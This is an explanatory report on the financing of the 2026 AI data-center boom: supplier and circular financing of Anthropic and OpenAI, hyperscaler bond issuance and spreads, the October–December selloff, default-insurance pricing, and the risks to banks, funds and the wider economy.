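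At the Lake Mariner data center, project companies sponsored by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build 378 megawatts of capacity. The neocloud Fluidstack will rent the buildings for at least ten years, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack to use them. Money from Anthropic's customers will therefore pass through Anthropic and Fluidstack to the project companies, which will use it to repay their lenders. Google has agreed to cover some of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

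Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. There is good evidence that lenders will finance Anthropic's suppliers when a richer company shares the risk, but much less evidence that they will do so otherwise. Only $4.5 billion of the chip loan had no guarantee from Broadcom. That portion carried 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion, though part of the difference reflects the order of repayment. A larger deal in October, worth $63 billion, also had Broadcom's support, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

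Suppliers can also use a contract to attract shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reports that Nscale, a London cloud company, won the contract weeks before it hoped to list in the United States. Its new shareholders would rely heavily on Anthropic's ability to pay. Anthropic also depends on its suppliers' investors, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that capacity may arrive late or never if suppliers cannot raise money.

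### Circular financing

Circular financing occurs when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends all of it on the chip maker's products, which cost $3 billion to make.

| | Chip maker | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the share sale | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
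| Cash from the chip sale | +$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Cost of making the chips | −$3 billion | None |
| Change in cash | −$3 billion | None |
| Revenue recorded | $10 billion | None |
| Profit recorded on the sale | $7 billion | None |
| Holds afterwards | $10 billion of shares | $10 billion of chips |
| Exposure | Loses up to $10 billion if the developer fails | Must earn back the chips' cost before they become outdated |

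The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, although it has $3 billion less cash. The developer owes nothing, but its earlier shareholders own a smaller part of the company. If the developer uses the chips for five years, it will record $2 billion of depreciation a year.

If the developer fails, the chip maker writes off its $10 billion of shares. Its $7 billion profit on the chips reduces the loss to $3 billion, which is what the chips cost to make. But if another customer would have paid cash for the same chips, the chip maker has also given up that sale, so the investment has cost it $10 billion. The deal therefore costs the chip maker least when nobody else wants the chips, which is also when its reported revenue most overstates demand.

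Actual deals are less circular than this. According to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure. Even if both invested the full amount, Anthropic would have to find at least half the $30 billion elsewhere.

Amazon's investment covers less of Anthropic's bill. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, or 12% of the minimum $110 billion that Anthropic must spend on Amazon's services. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon can invest another $20 billion and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. If those amounts don't overlap, Amazon could supply 44% of the $110 billion.

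Broadcom's arrangement comes closest to the example. Anthropic can pay part of its chip rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, about a quarter of the $161.2 billion it owes on the leases. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.54 billion if the notes stayed outstanding for five years.

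The best industry-wide figure comes from Fed governor Michael Barr, who said in November that hyperscalers and chip makers had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to Asianet Newsable. That total built up over several years and equals about an eighth of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026. It counts only equity, so it excludes loans such as Broadcom's notes. Barr spoke three days before Anthropic's listing, so the total probably also excludes the $26 billion private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

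### Whether supplier money inflates demand

Critics worry that these deals make demand look larger than customers' spending can support. In the example, the chip maker's investors see $10 billion of new sales, but no user of AI has paid for any of it. Those sales may lead investors to value the chip maker more highly, which would make its next investment easier to afford.

Suppliers can also report a profit on their shares in the customer. Fortune reports that Amazon's investment of around $8 billion in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on it in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose both cloud revenue and its paper gains.

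The criticism does not fit Anthropic's current purchases well. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid it $33.2 billion and its computing cost $18.8 billion, so it could have paid for all that computing without its suppliers' investments. Some of the revenue may not last. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Even without those customers, revenue would have easily exceeded the cost of computing.

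OpenAI's finances fit the criticism better. Its revenue in 2025 covered less than 40% of its spending, so investors supplied the rest. By February 2026, Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion. OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since then, but if it stays at $50 billion a year, the company will need far more outside money to meet its 2030 target. Supplier investment would then pay for computing that customers had not yet shown they wanted.

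Suppliers' money can still be useful at that stage, because a new technology may need years of spending before customers pay for it, and a supplier with large profits elsewhere can absorb the losses if they never pay. Barr noted that these investments are a small share of the larger firms' balance sheets but critical for the companies that receive them. Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when Anthropic's revenue was $41 million. By November 2026, public investors were willing to invest three times as much as the suppliers who bought shares alongside them.

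Some of the newer supplier support has stricter conditions tied to revenue. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic misses the revenue conditions in its agreement with Broadcom, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13%. Broadcom can also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would give it shares worth almost $118 for each $100 of notes. Anthropic would then have less supplier money, on worse terms, when its revenue was already below plan.

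## How much AI debt the credit markets can absorb

Suppliers have invested a little over $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups over several years, while companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026 alone. The buildout therefore depends far more on lenders than on suppliers. Aschenbrenner cited railways and wartime borrowing as evidence that capital markets were deep enough to fund it, but the bond sales of 2026 test that claim more directly.

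### AI borrowing compared with the whole market

The US corporate bond market is worth more than $10 trillion, according to Bloomberg. The Fed estimates outstanding advanced-computing debt at $1.1 trillion, equal to about a tenth of that.

The yearly flow of new debt is harder to absorb than the total. Many corporate bonds replace older ones, so investors can buy them with the cash from bonds that were just repaid. Net issuance subtracts these repayments and so measures the extra money investors have to find. Barclays forecast $2.46 trillion of US corporate bond sales in 2026 but only $945 billion of net issuance, according to *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion* (2026). The hyperscalers' $279 billion of bonds equals 11% of gross issuance and about 30% of net issuance. The net comparison is closer to the real burden because most of their borrowing is new. In July, CNA cited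 an estimate that their dollar debt had more than doubled since September 2025, to over $360 billion.

Published estimates of AI's share of borrowing differ because they count different things. The Fed puts the share at 31% for 2026, measuring all investment-grade debt for advanced computing against borrowing by nonfinancial companies. Vanguard counts only the five hyperscalers' debt and measures it against borrowing by all investment-grade borrowers, including banks. By that measure, the share is about 11% for 2026, up from 2% in 2023 and 2024.

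Hyperscalers and data-center developers accounted for about a third of the growth in global bond sales in the first ten months of 2026, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). The Chinese financial site ranks Amazon as the year's largest corporate bond issuer and the fourth-largest overall, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. The ranking must leave out regular government auctions, because the US Treasury is not on it.

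The OECD projected that nine large technology companies would make $4.1 trillion of capital expenditures from 2026 to 2030. It calculated that if they financed half of that with bonds, they would account for 15% of the usual yearly issuance worldwide. The projection looks low, since the five hyperscalers alone should spend $1.9 trillion in 2026 and 2027. Bloomberg Intelligence expects hyperscalers and neoclouds to spend almost $4.5 trillion over the next three years, according to 金融界. Bonds financed about a third of AI capital spending in 2026, by a Wells Fargo estimate in Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*. If bonds financed a third of the $4.5 trillion, the companies would sell about $500 billion of them a year, more than half of the net issuance that Barclays forecast for all US companies in 2026. The market could probably supply that much, but only if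 it grew quickly or other companies borrowed less.

Much of the debt is also long-dated, and investors limit their interest-rate risk. For the same rise in yields, a 30-year bond loses almost twice as much of its price as a ten-year bond. The Dallas Fed (2026) therefore converted the expected AI borrowing into ten-year bonds with the same total risk. It found that $300 billion of investment-grade AI bonds could add as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, about an eighth of what US Treasury sales add.

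### Limits on exposure

Investors can reach their limit on a company's bonds while still expecting it to repay. Many funds cap how much of one company's debt they hold. Suppose a $20 billion fund has a cap of 2%, or $400 million. It owns $300 million of Meta's bonds and $150 million of debt from a special-purpose company whose data center Meta rents and guarantees. Each holding is below the cap. If the fund's risk managers count them together, the total is $450 million and the fund has to sell $50 million, even though Meta is no more likely to default than before.

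Loren Moran of Wellington Management told KSL (2026) that by September some institutions were already nearing their limits once they added the debt of related financing vehicles to the parent company's. Separate legal entities help a technology company keep debt off its balance sheet, but they do not let investors who count this way lend it much more.

Index weights have the opposite effect on funds that track an index, because a company's weight rises as it borrows. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* calls buying the bonds in some form almost unavoidable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle had sold over $130 billion of bonds in 2026 by June, compared with $347 billion in the previous 29 years. MUFG put AI's weight in US investment-grade indexes at 18% at the end of 2025. JPMorgan put it at 14.5% of its own index in January, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing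 boom tests US bond market* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *US hyperscalers’ euro thirst*, gave about 7% in September. The lowest figure is the most recent, so the differences must come mostly from what each estimate counts as AI, such as whether it includes the power companies that supply data centers.

Active bond managers can hold less hyperscaler debt than their benchmark index does. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told KSL that many investors would rather keep cash to buy this debt later, if spreads widen further.

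None of these limits sets a fixed ceiling on AI borrowing. When funds that already own a lot of Meta's debt stop buying, Meta has to offer a higher yield to attract other investors. BlackRock's Russell Brownback told KSL that some companies with double-A ratings were paying spreads close to those of triple-B companies, which are rated several grades lower. At those spreads, an investor who normally lends to weaker companies can earn a similar return from a much stronger one.

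### Orders, concessions and spreads

Demand weakened as the sales continued. Orders for hyperscalers' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount sold in February 2026 to less than twice in July. Nvidia's $25 billion sale in June drew $80 billion of orders, or 3.2 times the amount sold. The median concession rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, but that comparison doesn't show how much concessions rose between February and July.

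Most of the new bonds lost value after they were sold. Of the 91 hyperscaler bonds issued in 2026 with comparable prices, 78 had higher yields on July 28 than at issue, by a median of about 22 basis points. Large sales also tended to lower the prices of older bonds. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July, for example, raised the spread on one of its existing 30-year bonds by about 20 basis points.

Spreads had also widened in autumn 2025, when four hyperscalers sold about $80 billion of bonds in three months. The average spread on a basket of their debt rose from 50 basis points in September to 78 in November, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). By August 2026, hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 had an average spread of 105 basis points, up from 44 a year earlier, Mint reports.

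Investors were still eager to buy bonds from companies outside AI. In September, the insurance broker Aon received $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds and cut the spread on its 30-year bond by 35 basis points during the sale. A month earlier, Alphabet had to offer investors a large concession. AI-related borrowers had an average spread of around 115 basis points, compared with 78 for investment-grade companies as a whole.

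Brownback attributes the difference to supply, and the orders for Aon's bonds support his view that investors had money but did not want more debt from the same few companies. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) considers another explanation. Hyperscalers pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long bonds, which could mean that investors think the ratings are too generous. If supply is the problem, spreads should narrow once hyperscalers borrow less, but they may not if the ratings are too generous.

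### Why companies kept borrowing as yields rose

When yields rise, companies normally postpone bond sales, which reduces the supply of new bonds and helps prices recover. This mechanism failed in 2026. Hans Mikkelsen of TD Securities, whom Vossos quotes, calls the new supply "price-insensitive" and expects spreads to widen further to accommodate it.

A hyperscaler has reason to keep building even if borrowing becomes more expensive. One extra percentage point of interest on $280 billion of bonds costs $2.8 billion a year, less than 0.4% of the five companies' $777 billion of capital expenditure. For a server that lasts five years, the capital recovery factor (the yearly payment that repays the investment with interest) is 23.7 cents per dollar invested at an interest rate of 6%, and 24.4 cents at 7%. If the server lasted only four years, the payment at 6% would be 28.9 cents. Overestimating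 the life of its chips by one year would therefore cost a company far more than an extra percentage point of interest. Arriving late in a market where customers are waiting for capacity could cost even more.

The extra interest adds up because the company pays it every year until the bond matures. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027. An extra percentage point on both years' borrowing would cost $7 billion a year. Companies of this size could still afford that. Strategists at the hedge fund Sona told clients that a rise in spreads of 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points would mainly lead hyperscalers to sell shorter-term bonds.

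Weaker AI companies do respond to the price of debt. CoreWeave said in November that it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at current yields through 2027, according to CNA. It expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which is secured on Nvidia chips and should cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. Borrowing to buy new equipment therefore costs CoreWeave far less than the 17.5% yield on its unsecured bonds suggests. Secured loans may also be partly responsible for that high yield, since chips pledged to one lender are unavailable to unsecured lenders if CoreWeave fails.

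### The selloff of October to December 2026

AI bonds and shares began falling together in October. The immediate cause was news of more borrowing. Broadcom had just begun raising $60 billion to finance chips for Anthropic and other companies. Reports then appeared that it was planning another large deal, for OpenAI, and that SpaceX wanted $40 billion to buy chips. By October 8, the cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX had risen to record levels. CoreWeave's bonds also fell sharply that month.

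Investors had also begun to doubt that the spending would pay off soon enough. Lichtenberg reports that 87% of the 23 market contacts the Fed surveyed in September and October named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. OpenAI's sales gave those doubts some basis. In October, the company expected its annualized revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, but in November it was still about $50 billion. Interest rates were also rising, which made it more expensive to wait for distant profits. Major central banks were tightening policy because of higher energy prices and inflation, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

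In November, politics added to a selloff that was already a month old. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and planned many bills on AI systems and data centers. Technology shares fell sharply on November 5. That day the average high-yield spread reached 348 basis points, the highest since May 2025, while the investment-grade spread rose only from 91 to 93, according to CNA. The election does not seem to have changed expectations for 2027 much. Karen Choi of Capital Group thought that regulation could affect spending from 2028 to 2030, but that companies had already committed to most of their projects for 2027.

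Tighter regulation could benefit some lenders. If the hyperscalers built less, they would borrow less, and their existing bonds might rise in price. Lenders to a half-built data center with no tenant paying rent would see no such gain. Lawrence Gillum of LPL Financial told Mint that a slowdown would help high-quality hyperscaler bonds and hurt the most indebted AI borrowers.

On December 2, CNA published a Reuters analysis that measured how 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033 changed over three months. The table's last column estimates the price loss on a five-year bond if government yields did not change, assuming a starting yield of 6%, or 12% for CoreWeave.

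| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Approximate fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points | 0.6% |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points | 1.3% |
| Data-center projects | 118 basis points | 5% |
| Oracle | 178 basis points | 7% |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 basis points | 18% |

Oversupply alone cannot explain this pattern, because the four strongest hyperscalers sold far more bonds than the data-center projects, yet their spreads rose much less. Investors were distinguishing between borrowers by how likely each was to repay, and doing so more carefully than in the first half of the year. Craig Nicol of Sona told CNA that investors had come to better understand the borrowers' finances and the structure of the debt.

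The tenant made a large difference to how much spreads rose. They rose by 61 basis points on bonds of Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data center to Amazon, and by 290 on bonds for the developer Galaxy's Helios campus, which is leased to CoreWeave. Galaxy sold the Helios bonds in late July at a yield of 9.875%, and by November 5 they traded at 89.25 cents on the dollar, a yield of 13%. Investors also worried about construction, so even with Amazon as the tenant, Black Pearl's bonds were not as safe as Amazon's own. In late November, S&P downgraded the secured bonds of the developer Edged Compute after delays in power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

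The 15-basis-point figure makes the strongest companies look somewhat better protected than they were, because the analysis left out bonds due after 2033. Long bonds fared worse, as Meta's 30-year bond sale in November showed. Meta, Alphabet and Oracle still completed large sales that month, but iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some other borrowers shelved theirs.

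### What default insurance prices imply

Investors can insure a bond with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the part of the debt that lenders do not recover. On October 8, five-year insurance on Oracle's debt cost 261 basis points, or $261,000 a year for $10 million of bonds.

Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40% of their money in a default, so the seller would pay $6 million. If the premium only covered expected losses, the yearly chance of default would be

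premium / (1 − recovery rate) = 2.61% / 0.6 = 4.35%

and the chance of at least one default in five years would be 1 − (1 − 0.0435)⁵, or about 20%. This is how Bloomberg can report that traders saw a default risk of more than 20% for Oracle, about 16% for SpaceX and more than 7% for Nvidia.

These percentages are almost certainly too high as forecasts, because the premium covers more than the insurance seller's expected losses. The seller also wants a profit, especially since a default is likely to come in a crisis, when the seller is losing money elsewhere. If Oracle's true chance of default over five years were 5%, the seller's expected loss would be about $61,000 a year, and the other $200,000 of the premium would be compensation for bearing the risk. The percentages also depend on a guess about the recovery rate. If lenders recovered only 20%, the same premium would imply a default chance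 of 15% instead of 20%.

A bank that has lent to several Oracle data centers may buy default insurance to stay within its own exposure limit, even if it doesn't expect a default, and Patria.cz's *Cena pojištění AI dluhu roste* notes that such demand pushes up the price. Insurance on Alphabet cost 56 basis points in August, which by the same formula implies an almost 5% chance of default within five years. Yet less than 1% of the investment-grade market has defaulted in 26 years, according to Mint, and Alphabet is one of the strongest companies in it.

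Changes in the price of default insurance are more informative than its level. Insurance on Oracle's debt cost 43 basis points in August 2025 and six times as much by October 2026, while insurance on Alphabet's debt rose from 33 to 56 basis points over the year to August. Demand for hedging may explain much of Alphabet's increase, but it is a less convincing explanation for Oracle's, since Oracle's credit rating is one step above junk and it was already spending more cash than it earned.

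### Whether AI borrowing crowds out other companies

Crowding out would mean other companies borrow less, or pay more to borrow, because investors have put their money into AI. The ECB's markets staff warned in August that this could affect even companies in unrelated industries, since investors may sell other bonds to make room for large hyperscaler deals. Hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the growth in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March. But the staff found that the sales had so far done little to disrupt prices for other borrowers, according to Dolan.

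Neither spreads nor the amounts sold in the United States give much sign that AI borrowers are displacing others. Aon benefited from investors who wanted something other than hyperscaler debt, when it should have struggled to find buyers if AI borrowers were taking money it needed. US corporate bond sales by early October were up about 30% on the year before, or almost $400 billion. AI borrowers had sold nearly $500 billion by then, compared with $136 billion of AI-related investment-grade debt in all of 2025. The counts do not match exactly, but they suggest that other companies borrowed about as much as they had in 2025. Banks' share of global bond sales fell to its lowest in at least ten years, but City AM attributes this to new rules that let banks hold less capital, which reduces their need to borrow.

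Some companies did hold back. In one week in early October, US companies sold $11.4 billion of bonds, when dealers had expected $25 billion to $30 billion. Antoine Baudron of MUFG told Vossos that several clients had put off deals because of "sticker shock" at the yields. But average US corporate yields had risen by about 1.2 percentage points during the year, while investment-grade spreads had risen by only about 0.2 points over a similar period. Most of the increase that deterred these companies therefore came from government yields. Inflation and government deficits contributed to that rise, and AI borrowing may have too, by competing for the same long-term investors.

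## What a late or missing payoff would do to lenders and the economy

AI could transform the economy and still lose money for the people who financed it. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a November 16 speech, quoted by Richter, that even if AI vastly improves productivity, returns may come later or be smaller than investors expect.

Delay is expensive because chips become outdated whether or not anyone rents them. A company that spends $10 billion on servers with a five-year life, at 6% interest, has to earn about $2.4 billion a year to break even. If customers arrive two years late and pay the planned price, the remaining three years of income are worth only $5.6 billion at the time of purchase. To break even, the company would have to charge 77% more than planned. It might also owe money on the servers after they had stopped earning, since Realtid reports that the ECB has found AI debts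 often outlast the useful life of the chips they pay for.

The gains could also go to customers. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) sees "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than expected. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* describes one way this could happen. Businesses might run small versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. They would still become more productive but would rent less computing from the data centers investors had paid for.

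### From disappointing revenue to a weaker economy

If AI revenue kept growing in 2027 but fell well short of what the builders planned for, they would probably finish the sites under construction and cancel many of the later ones. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 equals about 2.3% of US GDP, so a cut of one-third would remove spending worth almost 0.8% of GDP. US output would fall by less than that because part of the spending goes abroad.

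Suppliers would lose orders from companies they also own shares in. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular financing deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received this money got into trouble, its suppliers would have to lower both their sales forecasts and the value of their shares in it at the same time. The debt would also lose value, because its repayment depended on the same promises.

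Weaker borrowers would then have trouble replacing old loans. Moody's has warned about loans that mature between 2027 and 2029, iAfrica reports. Only two of the ten publicly traded neoclouds are profitable, according to the Greek news site Enikos, and the ten together owe about $100 billion, three times their yearly revenue. If they had to refinance all of it at rates five percentage points higher, the extra interest would take about 15% of that revenue. Some companies could draw on credit lines that private lending funds have already promised them. But Vamvakidis and Wu warn that borrowers may do this just as the funds run short of cash, leaving less credit for the companies that need it most.

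If tenants stopped paying rent, landlords and lenders would call on guarantees from companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia. According to Schroeder, the Fed thinks such support could limit the wider damage, because the largest firms can absorb losses that would ruin a smaller company. The Fed also warns that those firms' exposure may be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets show.

Share prices would probably start to fall before any of this, because investors sell when they expect trouble. Households that own shares would then spend less. If US households lost $10 trillion and cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by $300 billion a year, or about 0.9% of GDP. On these assumptions, the fall in share prices would do as much damage to the economy as the cut in data-center construction. Companies outside AI might also invest less as their customers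 cut back and credit became harder to get.

### Why Barr worries about leveraged funds

Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" on AI debt, because the amount is still limited. He worries more about hedge funds that have borrowed to buy shares. For example, a fund with $100 of its own money might borrow $200 to buy $300 of shares, from a lender that lets it hold up to three times its own money in shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $30, which leaves it with $70 of its own money and lowers its limit to $210 of shares. It must then sell $60 of its remaining $270 of shares, and those sales lower the price for other funds in the same position.

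Funds also have more borrowed money to unwind than they used to. Schroeder reports that leverage at hedge funds, particularly the largest, is at its highest since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013. Realtid's *IMF* reports that hedge funds' gross share positions and their borrowing against shares have grown from 10% of advanced economies' GDP in 2024 to about 15%. Small investors have also bought leveraged funds, many of which now bet on a single company's shares.

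In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which Aschenbrenner founded and named after his essay, had to sell in this way. It had borrowed heavily to buy concentrated AI positions, and when they lost money its lenders demanded more collateral. The IMF cites the case as an example of the danger. The case also shows that an investor who expects AGI may be unable to wait for it, because his lenders may want their money back first. The episode did not cause a crisis, but markets would find it harder to absorb sales by many large funds in the same week.

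### Who would bear the losses

Shareholders would lose the most money, and many of them are people saving for a pension who never chose to invest in AI. According to Realtid, US technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of the shares that the euro area's non-bank investors hold. If a pension fund had 20% of its share portfolio in these companies, a 40% fall in their price would cut the portfolio's value by 8%, even if every other share held its value.

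Private credit funds would lose money on loans to data centers and neoclouds. Those losses would reach pension funds, insurers and university endowments, which supply most of the funds' money, according to Social Europe. Private credit funds could also lose money if AI succeeds, because they have lent heavily to software companies and AI may take those companies' customers. PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability* gives this as one reason the share of the Fed's market contacts who named private credit as a risk rose from 22% in autumn 2025 to 50% the next spring.

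Insurers normally owe their policyholders fixed amounts, so an insurer's owners bear its investment losses until its capital runs out. Private credit firms have been buying insurers and can fill the insurers' portfolios with their own loans. If such an insurer failed, its parent might put in new money. Mint's *Chaos ahead?* notes that US states also have guarantee funds, to which healthy insurers contribute, but these funds would help little if most of the industry were in trouble at once.

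The ECB tested part of this scenario in May 2026 by simulating a severe global shock to private credit. Direct losses for euro-area institutions were "limited", according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds could lose more when the shock spread to shares, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies). That result supports Barr's view that a general fall in asset prices would do more harm than the first defaults.

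### How much the banks have at stake

The Fed's November report put the exposure of the largest US bank holding companies at close to $1 trillion. According to Mint, that covers large technology firms, data-center developers, financing vehicles for computing, and utility companies. UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* adds private credit structures. Much of this money should be safe whatever happens to AI, since Microsoft can repay its banks from software sales and a utility has other customers. But neither list includes loans to hedge funds, which banks make through their prime brokerage businesses and which Barr wants supervisors to watch.

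Narrower counts give much smaller totals.

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Close to $1 trillion | Largest US banks' exposure to technology firms, developers, financing vehicles, private credit and utilities |
| Chicago Fed, late 2025 | About $450 billion promised, of which $150 billion lent | Large US banks' business loans to AI-related industries |
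| ECB, June 2026 | €24.3 billion promised, of which €13.3 billion lent | Euro-area banks' financing of 165 large companies in the AI supply chain |

Borrowers had not yet used $300 billion of the credit in the Chicago Fed figure. A company that can no longer sell bonds will draw on its bank first, so the banks' exposure would grow just as the borrowers became riskier. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* provides the European figures, which help explain why the ECB does not consider euro-area banks materially exposed to a fall in AI assets.

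Banks have been trying to reduce their exposure to data center loans. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to sell parts of a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-related data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. Banks also use significant risk transfers, in which a bank keeps the loan but pays a credit fund or insurer to take some of the losses if the borrower defaults.

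Some of the risk that banks pass to private credit firms may return to them, because banks also lend to those firms and accept the firms' loans as collateral. If a fund took on a data center's risk and then failed, the fund's bank could lose money on a project it thought it had exited. Banks also provide funding lines to the special-purpose companies that own data centers, the BIS noted in March (Insurance Journal, 2026).

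An IMF stress test examined how banks would cope with an AI slowdown combined with fragile bond markets. Banks as a whole stayed resilient, but those with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test does not show how much of the damage came from the AI slowdown, since higher government bond yields alone would hurt banks.

### Where the official assessments differ

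Officials became more worried over the year as debt replaced cash. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were financing the boom mainly with equity, so a correction need not spread through the financial system. A month later Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson warned that losses from a change in sentiment could grow if AI companies borrowed a lot more, according to Treasury Today. They have since done so, and the IMF calculates that hyperscalers' share of the world's investment-grade bond issuance rose from less than 1% in 2024 to 10% in 2026. In October 2026 the IMF's deputy director Athanasios Vamvakidis said that "an AI market correction will affect the real economy," as quoted in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

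The remaining disagreement is mostly about where the danger is. Barr thinks large US banks have enough capital to act as a "bulwark", and the ECB is more worried about investment funds than banks. As early as July, the Bank of England pointed to borrowing in stock markets and AI companies' bond sales. The commentary in Social Europe disagrees with Barr most directly, arguing that defaults on private loans are a greater threat than a fall in share prices. It argues that a fall in share prices need not cause a crisis because banks and insurers own little AI equity.

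Barr seems more convincing about the near future, because leveraged funds can be forced to sell within days, while a private loan may take years to go bad. But his confidence about direct losses depends on the debt being small, and another year or two of borrowing at the 2026 pace would weaken his argument considerably.

In the Fed's survey of market contacts, the share naming AI as a risk rose from 30% to 87% in a year. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 87% represents just 20 people and they had different risks in mind. Some meant cyberattacks, while others meant complex financing or disappointing earnings.

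### Bubbles funded by debt and by shares

*Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, examined housing and stock market bubbles in 17 countries over 140 years. They found that bubbles accompanied by credit booms made financial crises more likely, and that deeper recessions and slower recoveries followed when those bubbles burst. Housing bubbles financed by credit did the most damage, while stock market bubbles without a credit boom did much less.

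Losses on debt can spread to people who had nothing to do with the original investment. If a $100 project financed entirely by shareholders turns out to be worth $50, they lose $50 and nobody defaults. If a bank had lent $80 of the $100, shareholders would lose $20 and the bank $30. A bank that keeps $10 of capital for every $100 of loans would then have to raise new capital or cut its lending by $300, and most of that cut would fall on borrowers outside AI.

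By this standard, the AI boom in late 2026 is still closer to one funded by shares, though it is moving toward debt. Bonds paid for about a third of AI capital spending in 2026, and all outstanding debt for advanced computing came to about half of what Amazon was worth in March. The lenders are also less fragile than banks, because a pension fund that loses money on a data center does not have depositors who can suddenly withdraw their savings.

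The comparison is less comforting for two reasons. The study measured credit mainly by bank lending, so it offers little evidence about a boom financed by bonds and private funds. A company's accounts also do not show the money that hedge funds and small investors borrowed to buy its shares, so an AI company with no debt could still be at the center of a leveraged bubble.

### Whether governments would step in

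OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the question of government support in November 2025, when she suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon clarified that OpenAI was not seeking one, and Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major developers, so if one failed, others would take its place.

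Sacks's argument works for a single company that loses to its rivals, but it is weaker if demand for computing falls everywhere, because the surviving companies would not want the failed company's data centers. A government that considers AI vital to national security might also find it hard to let several developers close.

Support could also reach AI's lenders indirectly, through a rescue of the banks or insurers that had financed them. US law tries to discourage investors from counting on this. FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that one of the legal purposes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the body of US regulators that watches for systemic risks, is to end any expectation among the shareholders and creditors of large financial companies that the government will protect them. That purpose does not cover AI developers, but governments may have less money to spend anyway.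 Vamvakidis and Wu point out that high public debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave much less room to support the economy than in the past.

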